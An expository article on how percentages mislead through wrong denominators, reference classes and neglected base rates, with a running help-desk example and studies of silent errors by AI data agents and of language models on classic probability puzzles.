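# Wrong denominators and reference classes in statistics reported by AI

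## What a percentage claims, and how it can be wrong with correct arithmetic

A percentage is one count divided by another, the denominator, and multiplied by a hundred. Twelve complaints in 400 deliveries is 3%, and twelve in 40 is 30%. Readers often see neither count, only the percentage and a few words about what it is a percentage of. They trust that this description matches the cases counted in the denominator.

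Companies have begun to give work that analysts used to do to data agents, which are language models that answer questions about data by writing and running code or database queries. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude handles 95% of the company's own business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy overall. The division causes little trouble. Anthropic's data team says the hard part is matching a user's question to the right things in the data, and considers the query trivial once that match is right.

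### Five commitments in one rate

Anyone who states a rate takes a position on five points, even if the sentence mentions only one or two of them:

- the unit of count, which is the thing counted once, such as a patient, a visit or a ticket;
- the target population, meaning the cases that the question, or the reported sentence, is about;
- the time period;
- the condition counted, which a case must meet to enter the upper number;
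- the treatment of missing cases, for which the data do not show whether the condition holds.

Ordinary questions don't specify most of this. Anthropic gives the example of counting active users. Someone has to decide which actions make a user active (the condition), whether to include fraudulent accounts (the population) and how far back to look (the period). The word "users" is also unclear, because a company's database may hold several identifiers for the same people, and counting some of them inflates the total. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, quote a colleague who struggles to tell similar tables apart, some of which include logged-out users and some of which don't. An analyst who picks one of these tables also chooses the population, perhaps without noticing.

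In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) consider a harder question, which asks where in a company's sales regions the average active customer brought in the most revenue during the previous quarter, with trial accounts left out. They propose that an agent write down its commitments in a short structured record, and their example names the population (active non-trial customers), the period, the numerator and the denominator. The denominator counts distinct customer identifiers, because a customer with six revenue records could otherwise count six times. But the example does not specify whether to count active customers with no revenue record in the quarter. Including them gives revenue per active customer, while excluding them gives revenue per paying customer, which is higher.

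### An invented help desk

In an invented example, a help desk received 1,000 support tickets in one quarter and closed 700 of them. Customers rated 400 of the closed tickets and marked 320 of those as satisfactory. A manager asks how satisfied customers are with support.

| Calculation | Result | Sentence that the figure supports |
|---|---|---|
| 320 / 400 | 80% | Of the tickets that customers rated, 80% got a satisfactory rating. |
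| 320 / 700 | 46% | Of the tickets that staff closed, 46% got a satisfactory rating. |
| 320 / 1,000 | 32% | Of the tickets that customers opened, 32% got a satisfactory rating. |

All three divisions are correct and all three sentences are true. It would be a mistake, though, to write that customers were satisfied with 80% of support tickets. The target population of that sentence is all 1,000 tickets, but the analysis set, meaning the rows actually counted, is only the 400 with a rating. "80% of customers are satisfied" adds a second mistake by changing the unit of count from tickets to customers. A single customer who opened and praised ten tickets accounts for ten of the 320.

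Dividing by 400 is a normal choice. Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, says in its documentation that a satisfaction score of 90% means 90% of the ratings received over the past 60 days were positive. The metric formulas in a thread on its user forum, *Satisfaction reports incorrect*, also divide good tickets by rated tickets. The formulas count tickets separately depending on whether the customer received a survey. This matters for the fifth commitment because customers who ignored a survey and customers who never saw one are missing for different reasons.

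### Why dividing by 1,000 does not settle it

The 32% figure correctly gives the share of all tickets that earned a satisfactory rating, and a manager who distrusts the 80% may use it as the cautious figure. But it is weaker than it looks as an estimate of how many customers were satisfied with the help they got, because it treats all 600 unrated tickets as failures. Although the denominator now matches the population, the numerator counts satisfactory ratings rather than all cases where the customer was satisfied, so the sentence "customers were satisfied with 32% of tickets" still lacks support.

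What the data do allow is a range. If every one of the 600 unrated tickets left an unhappy customer, the satisfied share is 320 in 1,000, or 32%. If every one left a happy customer, it is 920 in 1,000, or 92%. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general form for election polls. Write *r* for the share of cases with an answer, *s* for the satisfied share among those, and *u* for the unknown satisfied share among the rest. Then

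satisfied share among all cases = *s* × *r* + *u* × (1 − *r*).

With *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.4, this comes to 0.32 + 0.6*u*. Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the total can range from 0.32 to 0.92. That range is 60 percentage points wide, the same as the share of missing cases.

Dominitz and Manski also compare single figures by their worst possible error. In the help desk example, both of the manager's candidates do worse on this measure than the midpoint of the range, 62%, which could be wrong by at most 30 points. The 80% figure could be wrong by 48 points, if the truth were 32%, and the 32% figure could be wrong by 60, if the truth were 92%. This favors 62% only if a single figure is required and nothing more is known about the silent customers, and it gives no reason to think the truth is near 62%.

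Collecting more tickets would not narrow the range, which would still run from 32% to 92% if the desk handled 100,000 tickets and customers rated the same share of them. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems like this one, which remain however large the sample is, from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Published margins of error cover only the imprecision. A New York Times/Siena College poll of June and July 2024 reached 1,532 registered voters after calling more than 113,000, and its stated margin was 2.8 percentage points. If we assume nothing about the people who did not respond, the formula above shows that support for Donald Trump over Joe Biden among all the voters called could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 99%.

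The obvious complaint against such ranges is that nobody believes either extreme. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly conservative treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, and that Cochran played it down in 1977 because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which would make 80% the right answer for all 1,000 tickets. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments, and it seems doubtful for customer ratings. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, point out that whether a customer submits a rating depends on the rating the customer would have given, and that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write online product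 reviews. So the 600 unrated tickets may well differ from the 400 rated ones, and it is hard to guess in which direction.

The width of the range seems better read as a measure of how much any single figure depends on assumptions about the unrated tickets. Assuming that between 50% and 80% of them ended well gives a range of 62% to 80% for all tickets, and a reader can then dispute the 50%. Chen and colleagues instead look for evidence in the transcripts that help desks often keep of unrated conversations, which a language model can read to narrow the range under stated conditions. Counting only closed tickets also narrows the range. It is doubtful that a customer can be satisfied with the resolution of a ticket that is still open. If the manager meant closed tickets, only 300 ratings are missing, and the satisfied share lies between 46% and 89%.

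### Denominator errors and reference class errors

A denominator error occurs when a rate's analysis set differs from its target population and the report does not disclose the difference. "Customers were satisfied with 80% of support tickets" is a denominator error because the rate covers only the 400 tickets that customers rated. "Customers gave satisfactory ratings to 80% of the tickets they rated" describes the same rows accurately. Because the error is a mismatch between the rows and the wording, an analyst can correct it by counting other rows or by writing a narrower sentence. For the help desk, only the narrower sentence is possible, because nobody has ratings for the other 600 tickets.

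A reference class is the set of cases whose frequency someone uses to judge a question or a single case. A reference class error is applying a correctly computed rate to a question or case that the class does not fit. Suppose the help desk correctly labels its 80% as a share of rated tickets, and a manager then takes it as the chance that a customer whose ticket has been open for six weeks is content. Every rated ticket was closed, so the manager needs a different class, not a better label. Philosophers have long disputed which class is the right one for a single case.

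### How a data agent arrives at a figure

An agent reads the question, picks tables, writes code, reads the output and writes a sentence. In CodeGen, the simplest method *InsightEval* (2025) describes, the model receives a goal and column descriptions, writes all the code in one pass, and turns the results into a plain-language finding. Other agents work in a loop. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) let five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-4.6-Sonnet, write and run Python in a notebook that kept its contents between requests, with up to 40 steps per request. OpenAI's internal agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 in January 2026, searches 70,000 datasets and tries again when an intermediate result looks wrong.

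Each step can settle one of the five commitments. The choice of table determines what one row stands for and which cases are available. The code narrows the cases further, sometimes by default, as when an average over a rating column skips the blanks. If a user of OpenAI's agent gives no dates and does not answer its request for clarification, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. The closing sentence then defines the population again in words, but no step ensures that those words match the rows.

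A denominator can be wrong even when every step runs without failing. Xu and colleagues at OpenAI mention one sign of trouble, a query that returns zero rows, but a query that returns 400 rows when the question called for 1,000 looks normal. A wrong result with no sign of failure is called a silent error, and denominator errors tend to be silent.

In *Fail Loudly* (September 2026), Yan, Deng and colleagues counted silent errors by DS-STAR, an agent that checks its own work in repeated rounds. They reported its results on 1,054 data-analysis tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those it gave a wrong answer that looked normal. These 405 errors are a fair test of the five commitments because they make up 70% of the zero-scored runs, 42% of the runs that delivered a substantive answer and 38% of all tasks. A reader who saw only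 the 70% and took it as the agent's rate of silent errors on such tasks would have nearly double the right figure, 38%.

Agents also tend to answer when no answer is available. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) concerns outside data services that return responses that look successful but don't answer the request. Across seven open models, unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of such cases. Warnings alone did little, and 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong because the agents defaulted to giving a number. A short instruction permitting the reply "cannot be determined" cut that to 18.2%, although the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 59%. For satisfaction across all 1,000 tickets, "cannot be determined from the ratings" is close to the best possible reply.

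Yan and colleagues sort the silent errors in their study by main cause into five groups: scope or selection, transformation, calculation, output, and data that the agent made up or could not support. Denominator errors fall mostly under scope or selection, which also includes mistakes such as using the wrong source.

Calculation mistakes are a separate problem and sometimes easier to catch. In the teaching text *Checking Your Work*, a language model compares natural gas production, recorded in thousands of cubic metres, with consumption, recorded in millions. The code runs and every row belongs in the calculation, but the mismatched units make the ratio wrong by a factor of 1,000. Alberta, a major exporter, produces roughly five to ten times as much gas as it consumes, so a reader who knows the industry will doubt a ratio in the thousands. An 80% satisfaction score is harder to question this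 way, because 46% and 32% would also be believable for a help desk.

A fabricated figure also differs in having no data behind it, so asking for the query and its output can expose it. Asking for the query and output behind the 80% would turn up 400 real ratings and a correct division.

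## How to choose the reference class

To predict whether the customer with the six-week-old ticket will be satisfied, the manager could use the satisfaction rate for all customers, for customers whose tickets took more than a month, for customers with billing problems, or for this customer's earlier tickets. The case belongs to all of these classes, and their rates may differ widely. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

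### Venn's observation and Reichenbach's rule

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. One of his examples is John Smith, a man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposes that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, that 90 in 100 residents of India do, and that only 20 in 100 cancer patients do. The three figures can all be true because they describe different groups, but they lead to very different expectations about Smith. Examining Smith doesn't show which group is the right one for him, because he has indefinitely many attributes and each puts him in another group.

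Venn thought some reference classes were better than others. He advised choosing a group that resembles the person in as many respects as possible but still has enough members to give a stable average. Each added attribute, such as Smith's trade or home town, makes the group more like him but also smaller. In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard version of this advice, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn writes in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* (2012) that almost every later account keeps some form of the rule.

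A narrower reference class usually gives more accurate forecasts. In one of Thorn's examples, 40% of dogs live at least twelve years, but 70% of dachshunds do. Someone who forecasts 0.4 for every dachshund will have an average squared error of 0.30, while someone who forecasts 0.7 will have 0.21. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* (2017) shows more generally that preferring the more specific class gives the best accuracy of any principled policy under every proper scoring rule, meaning every way of scoring forecasts that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their probabilities. However, the result assumes that the frequencies are known exactly, and a real class of a dozen tickets gives only a rough estimate. This is why the word "reliable" matters so much in Reichenbach's rule, though the rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough.

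### Two objections to the narrowest class

The narrowest class contains only Smith. Its survival rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the year is over. Requiring reliable statistics rules this class out, but then how narrow the class can be depends on what data exist. An insurer with more records would use a narrower class and could quote a different survival rate for Smith.

The other objection is that two classes can overlap without either containing the other. Venn imagines that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira and that nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true whether almost every English tuberculosis patient died there or almost every one recovered. Venn thought most people would use the tuberculosis statistic for Smith, but this choice relies on medical knowledge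 that neither statistic contains. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases and collecting statistics on the overlap.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a legal puzzle about reference classes, in a version by the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he paid looks like 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether the reference class is everyone at the rodeo, the Boy Scouts or the Canadians.

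In this case, however, the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. An analyst who converted the counts to percentages and then argued about which percentage to use would miss this. Most conflicts between classes can't be resolved this way, but it's worth checking the raw counts for information about the overlap before giving up.

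### Hájek's argument that every theory of probability has the problem

The reference class problem is most obvious for frequentism, which defines a probability as a relative frequency in some class, and many philosophers have considered it fatal to that view. Alan Hájek's 2007 paper "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" argues that frequentism's main rivals also have versions of the problem.

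In the classical theory, probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases, so someone has to decide which cases are equally possible. In the logical theory, it is how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, which depends on whether the evidence describes Smith as English or as tubercular. In the propensity theory, it is the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce an outcome, which leaves open which features of Smith's situation belong to the set-up. Subjectivists treat probability as a person's degree of belief. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent, they need no reference class, but then almost any belief about Smith is acceptable. If they also require beliefs to follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

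Hájek concedes that some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem. He calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. This complaint seems fair when a theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, since an insurer could not set a premium from consistency alone.

Hájek also splits the problem into a metaphysical question and an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what Smith's true probability of dying is. Hájek thinks this question disappears once we accept that probabilities are always conditional. Smith has one probability of death given cancer and another given residence in India, and asking for the probability with no condition is like asking whether Smith is taller without saying than whom. The epistemological question is which of these conditional probabilities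 to act on, and Hájek admits that it remains.

Later authors have mostly argued about how much that remaining question matters. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) responds to Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors should interpret probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan thinks this misses the real difficulty of deciding which considerations are relevant to the patient. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) instead argues that the reference class problem is not a problem, because probabilities are predictions constructed with a model. That may well settle the metaphysical question, but a doctor with one model that predicts 10% and another that predicts 40% still has to decide how to treat the patient.

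### The reply from theories of direct inference

Direct inference uses the frequency of a trait in a class to infer the probability that one member has it. If 5% of dogs have fleas, we may infer a probability of 0.05 that Flint, the neighbour's dog, has them. Thorn complains that critics usually just describe the reference class problem and treat it as decisive. He thinks Hájek's scepticism about direct inference depends on peculiarities of Reichenbach's account, and that better rules can answer much of it.

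Thorn, following the philosopher John Pollock, calls the central rule subset defeat. Let freq(*T* | *R*) be the share of class *R* that has property *T*. If Flint is in *R* and freq(*T* | *R*) = *r*, that is a reason to give Flint a probability *r* of having *T*. The reason fails if we also know that Flint is in a smaller class *R′* within *R* where the frequency is different. For example, if we know Flint is a dachshund, the 70% for dachshunds defeats the 40% for dogs.

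Read literally, the rule rejects too many statistics. Flint alone is a subset of the dachshunds, and the frequency in that subset is either 0 or 1, so the rule would reject the 0.7. Henry Kyburg's remedy was to state what we know about each class as a range, and to use the narrower class only if its range conflicts with the broader one's. Suppose 25% of Californians have degrees, and all we know about southern Californians is that the figure is between 10% and 40%. Then we use the 25% even for someone from the south. The range for the class containing only Flint is 0 to 1, which can't conflict with any other range, so the 0.7 stands.

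Thorn found a case where this remedy gives the wrong answer. Of the balls in a company's urns, 51% are red. Someone draws a ball from an urn of 100, and an inspection shows that exactly 49 of the 100 are white. The urn's share of red balls is therefore between 0 and 51%. Since that range includes 51%, Kyburg's rule keeps the probability of red at 0.51, which would be right only if every ball that isn't white were red. Thorn proposes a stricter test, which rejects the broader statistic whenever we know more about the subset than we would know about an arbitrary subset of the same size. The inspection counts as extra knowledge, but knowing that Flint's own frequency is 0 or 1 does not, because that is true of any single dog.

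A reference class can also be rigged. Suppose 30 of 100 dachshunds die before age twelve, and someone defines a class as those 30 plus Flint. This class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and at most 1 in 31 of its members reaches twelve. Thorn excludes such a class because a direct inference assumes that the individual can't be told apart from the other members in any relevant way. Here we know that the other members die before twelve, but we don't know whether Flint does.

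These rules don't decide between two overlapping classes like Venn's. Kyburg and Choh Man Teng suggest reporting the range between the two frequencies. Thorn goes further in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* (2019) and derives a single figure. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat, where 60% of residents own cars, and on the third floor, where 40% do. Thorn pairs every south-facing resident with every third-floor resident and keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. The share of car-owning pairs among these is

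*r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)),

which is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or 50%.

The formula ignores the rate for the whole building, though its answer for Robert looks sensible. Suppose 70% of all residents own cars, and the figure is also 70% on the third floor and on the south side. Floor and side then appear to make no difference, so the natural estimate for Robert is 70%. The formula gives 84%, the answer you would get by assuming that half the building owns cars and that floor and side are unrelated among both owners and non-owners. The range can also miss the true figure, as it does for Alfred, whose true figure of 100% lies outside the range of 67% to 90%. Reichenbach's advice to count the overlap seems the best of the three, and an analyst with the residents' records can often follow it with one more query. The difficulty is serious only when the overlap contains few or no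 cases.

### What changes with thousands of predictions

A hospital might use a model to give each of its patients a probability of readmission within twelve weeks. Each probability depends on an implicit grouping of similar patients. Because the choice of grouping is somewhat arbitrary, two equally good models trained in the usual ways can disagree about many people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects and another, equally accurate model would approve.

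Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale and argue that having many cases makes it easier to solve. They call a model consistent with a class if its average prediction for that class is within a small tolerance *ε* of the observed rate. The problem at scale arises when two models are consistent with every class anyone has checked but differ by more than *ε* on more than a fraction *ε* of the population.

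Their solution, a procedure called Reconcile that they developed with Scott Weinstein, uses the disagreement between the two models to define a new class. It groups the people for whom the first model's prediction is higher by more than *ε*, and separately those for whom the second model's is. At least one of these groups must contain a fraction *ε*/2 or more of the population. The models' average predictions in that group differ by more than *ε*, so the observed rate cannot be within *ε*/2 of both.

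Suppose two models disagree about 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients, with one predicting an average readmission risk of 30% and the other 10%. If the hospital readmitted 28% of them, the second model's predictions were 18 points too low on average. Adding 18 points to each of its predictions for this group reduces its average squared error there by 0.18², or about 0.03. The Reconcile algorithm repeats such corrections until no large disagreement remains. It must eventually stop, because each correction lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount and the error can't fall below zero.

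With high probability, the two final models are at least as accurate as the originals, and they differ by more than *ε* on at most a fraction *ε* of the population. Roth and Tolbert estimate that if the starting models had a squared error of 0.1 or less, agreement within 5 percentage points on 95% of people, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. Recording more information about each person does not increase the number of data points needed. Reconcile tests the models against outcomes, while much other work on conflicting models combines their outputs into one prediction, as *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes.

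None of this settles what will happen to a particular patient. She may be among the 5% about whom the models still disagree. Even if they agree on 20% for her, the evidence is only that about 20% of patients in some large groups containing her were readmitted, and she might belong to a smaller group with a very different rate. A class containing only her is too small for the procedure to test and would supply only one outcome. Roth and Tolbert say that the individual problem remains. The guarantee also applies only to the population the data came from, so someone has to choose that population before the procedure starts.

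### Reference class forecasting

Planners face the individual problem whenever they estimate the cost of a single project. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to be too optimistic when they reason from the details of their own plan and ignore how similar ventures turned out, a form of base-rate neglect. Reference class forecasting corrects for this by basing the estimate on the distribution of costs in similar past projects. An early application, in October 2004, was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost £320 million, and reviewers using the method estimated an 80% chance that £400 million would be enough. The line opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. One overrun can't refute an 80% estimate, but the reviewers had warned that £400 million was probably too low, because their guidelines were meant for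 projects at the point of the decision to build and the tram was at an earlier, riskier stage. People who use the method call disputes over which cases count as similar "reference class tennis". The author of a psychology textbook, for example, could estimate the writing time from all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. Using past cases is better than relying on the plan alone, but planners still have to decide which of these classes to use.

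### Fixed and open populations

A manager who asks what share of the tickets opened last quarter got a satisfactory rating has already specified the population. In the help desk example, the correct answer is 320 in 1,000, or 32%, not 80%. Reichenbach's rule doesn't apply because it is meant for judging single cases, and the manager wants the rate for all tickets, not for a narrower, better-documented set.

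The question "How satisfied are customers with support?" doesn't specify a population. An analyst could reasonably use rated tickets, closed tickets, or customers counted once each, as long as they say which they chose. A manager who sees only "80%" can't tell that another equally reasonable choice gives 46%. Hiding the choice would do little harm if all the reasonable populations gave about the same rate.

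We can rule out some reference classes even when we don't know which one is best. For the customer who has waited six weeks, several classes of slow tickets might be suitable, but the 80% figure for rated tickets doesn't fit.

Many questions determine only part of the reference class. Dutta and Moharir's question about revenue per active customer excludes trial accounts, so an agent that includes them has made an error, but it leaves open whether to count active customers with no revenue. A company's written definition of "active customer" might settle this, even if the person asking never mentioned it. Without such a definition, the agent can ask which population the user means, or pick one and name it in the answer.

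## Base rates and reversed percentages

Two analysts can report very different percentages for the same population because they divide by different parts of it. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 10 of them have. Nine of the 10 ill people test positive, and so do 89 of the 990 healthy people. The test detects 90% of the ill people, but those same nine are only about 9% of the 98 people who test positive.

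### Bayes' theorem in counts

A base rate is how common something is in the whole population, before any further evidence about a case. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Bayes' theorem combines the base rate with the test's performance to give the probability that someone with a positive result is ill. If P(ill | positive) means the probability of being ill given a positive result, then

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive).

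The right side of the theorem is (0.9 × 0.01) / 0.098, or about 0.092. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000 gives 9/98, which is the same division we did with the counts.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 people had the disease and the test worked equally well, 90 ill people and 81 healthy people would test positive, so 53% of those who tested positive would be ill. Someone who knows only that the test detects 90% of cases can't tell how likely a person who tests positive is to be ill.

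*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* distinguishes two mistakes that often occur together. The inverse fallacy is to take the probability that an ill person tests positive, say 90%, as the probability that a person who tests positive is ill. Base-rate neglect is to give too little weight to how rare the disease is. Both mostly begin with misunderstanding the problem, before any arithmetic. In law, the inverse fallacy is called the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the probability of finding the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that these two probabilities are easy to confuse when stated in ordinary words.

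### The same reversal in a sales summary

Suppose 2,000 customers of a software company bought an upgrade, including 400 of its 500 heavy users. Then 80% of heavy users are buyers, but only 20% of buyers are heavy users. A summary that says "80% of buyers are heavy users" has a denominator error, because it describes the 2,000 buyers with a percentage calculated from the 500 heavy users. A marketing team that believed the summary and advertised only to heavy users would expect to reach 80% of buyers but would reach only 20%.

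The two percentages differ by a factor of four because there are four times as many buyers as heavy users. In general,

share of buyers who are heavy users = share of heavy users who are buyers × (number of heavy users / number of buyers).

The two shares are equal only if the groups are the same size (or if they don't overlap at all).

Even the correct 80% doesn't show that heavy users are especially likely to buy. That depends on how many users the company has in total, which neither percentage gives.

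| | If the company has 2,500 users | If the company has 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who bought | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Other users who bought | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,600 of 9,500 (17%) |
| All users who bought | 2,000 of 2,500 (80%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) |

Heavy users are just as likely to buy as other users in the smaller company, and almost five times as likely in the larger one. The last row is the base rate, which a reader needs to tell the two companies apart.

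### Experiments with people

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for any description should be 5.44 times as high in the second group as in the first, so if the first group puts the probability at 50%, the second should put it at about 84%. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

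The participants knew how to use the base rate. When they were given no description of a man, they answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. They also read about Dick, a married man of thirty with high ability who was well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to give no clue to Dick's profession, so the base rate should still have determined the answer, but the typical answer in both groups was 50%.

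In the taxicab problem, also from Kahneman and Tversky, a cab causes an accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and a court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones and 17 of the 85 Blue ones green. The correct probability that the cab was Green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem to 52 people. Their median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy, and only about a tenth of the answers were near 41%.

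Another of her problems looks more like a data summary. She told 37 people that the percentage of suicides among young adults was three times as large for single people as for married people, and that 80% of the age group was married. She asked how many of 100 suicides would be single people. The most common answer was 75, which would be right if the two groups were the same size. But there are 20 single people for every 80 married ones, so the ratio of single to married suicides is 60 (20 × 3) to 80, and about 43 in 100 would be single.

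Bar-Hillel thought that people leave out base rates because they consider them irrelevant, not because they can't combine two uncertain figures. When the taxicab problem had two witnesses who disagreed, nearly everyone gave an answer between the witnesses' figures but still ignored the proportions of cabs. She then changed the story so that the base rate seemed to bear on the particular case. One of two motors had caused 85% of a plant's past breakdowns, and a fallible device indicated that the other had caused this one. The numbers were unchanged, and the median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. The medians for four other stories of this kind ranged from 38% to 75%, however, so the change helped unevenly. *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), the published article, keeps relevance as the main explanation.

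### Natural frequencies

In one standard problem, the base rate of breast cancer is 1%, and the chance of a positive mammogram is 80% for women with cancer and 9.6% for women without it. The probability of cancer after a positive result is 7.8%, but in a 1982 study by David Eddy, 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, blamed such errors on how experimenters had presented the numbers.

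Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine a physician without books who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a disease. Eight of the 10 had a certain symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. To estimate the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease, the physician needs only the 8 and the 95, because 8 of the 103 people with the symptom had the disease, or 7.8%. She doesn't need to adjust for how rare the disease is, because its rarity is already why the 95 is so much larger than the 8. Such counts are called natural frequencies. They are whole-number counts of cases as they occur, without anyone fixing in advance how many ill and healthy people to include.

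With such counts, people with no statistical training used Bayesian reasoning for up to half of their answers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later reported a figure of 46% for physicians, a large improvement on Eddy's physicians, though about half of the answers were still wrong. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* concludes from the wider literature that no single remedy works consistently across tasks, formats and groups of people.

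The condition about fixed group sizes is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher uses the test from the start of this section on 100 ill people and 100 healthy ones. Ninety of the ill and nine of the healthy test positive, so 91% of the positives are ill. The counts are whole numbers and the division is correct, but the researcher chose a base rate of 50%. In the original population of 1,000, only 9% of positives are ill. The 91% therefore applies only to the study, and readers who saw the counts couldn't tell this unless they also knew how the researcher recruited people.

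### Koehler's objection

By the 1990s, many psychologists considered it settled that people ignore base rates. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that the field had overstated the finding. He read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the numbers are given as frequencies, or when the base rate is more reliable than the other evidence. The engineer and lawyer study partly supports him, since the gap between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. "Neglect" fits that result better if it means giving base rates too little weight rather than none.

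Koehler also questioned the standard of correctness, because base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, and applying Bayes' theorem mechanically can itself be a mistake. A commentary printed beside Gigerenzer's *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* objects that experimenters simply announce the relevant base rate, whereas people making real decisions have to find it and check that it is accurate. Gigerenzer faced this problem on his way to an HIV test. About 2 in 10,000 German men had the virus, which made a false positive far more likely than a true one, but he belonged to several groups with different rates and didn't know which to use. Bar-Hillel had already accepted a version of this point, writing that if someone knows the share of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened, that share can legitimately replace the figure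 for the whole city.

*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, calls his critique persuasive but perhaps overstated, and defends laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. The defence seems right for reversed percentages. People can reasonably disagree about which base rate applies to a taxi accident, but no choice of base rate makes "80% of heavy users are buyers" mean the same as "80% of buyers are heavy users".

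### The same puzzles for language models

In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven language models twelve tasks from psychology, including puzzles of this kind, ten times each. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning in 69.2% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the smallest Llama 2. Most wrong answers differed from the ones people typically give, and the same model often gave different answers to the same question.

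The 69.2% is a share of answers to all twelve tasks, including the Monty Hall problem and several others unrelated to base rates. Only one problem, about a test for AIDS, concerned reversed conditional probabilities, and it came in a standard and an easier version. This was the only problem on which the models, like people, scored higher with the easier version, and all of them did except the Llamas. On other problems the models often did better with the standard version, perhaps because it was in their training data.

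*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and newer models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right. But the question the paper lists under base-rate neglect is the Linda problem, which tests whether a model rates "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller". A model can answer it correctly without using a base rate.

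*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included base-rate neglect in its tests of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Adding a cue meant to bias the model moved its judgments by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average. These averages also cover anchoring, sunk costs and status quo bias, so they don't show how much any model neglected base rates. Prompts intended to reduce the bias slightly lowered accuracy on these judgments.

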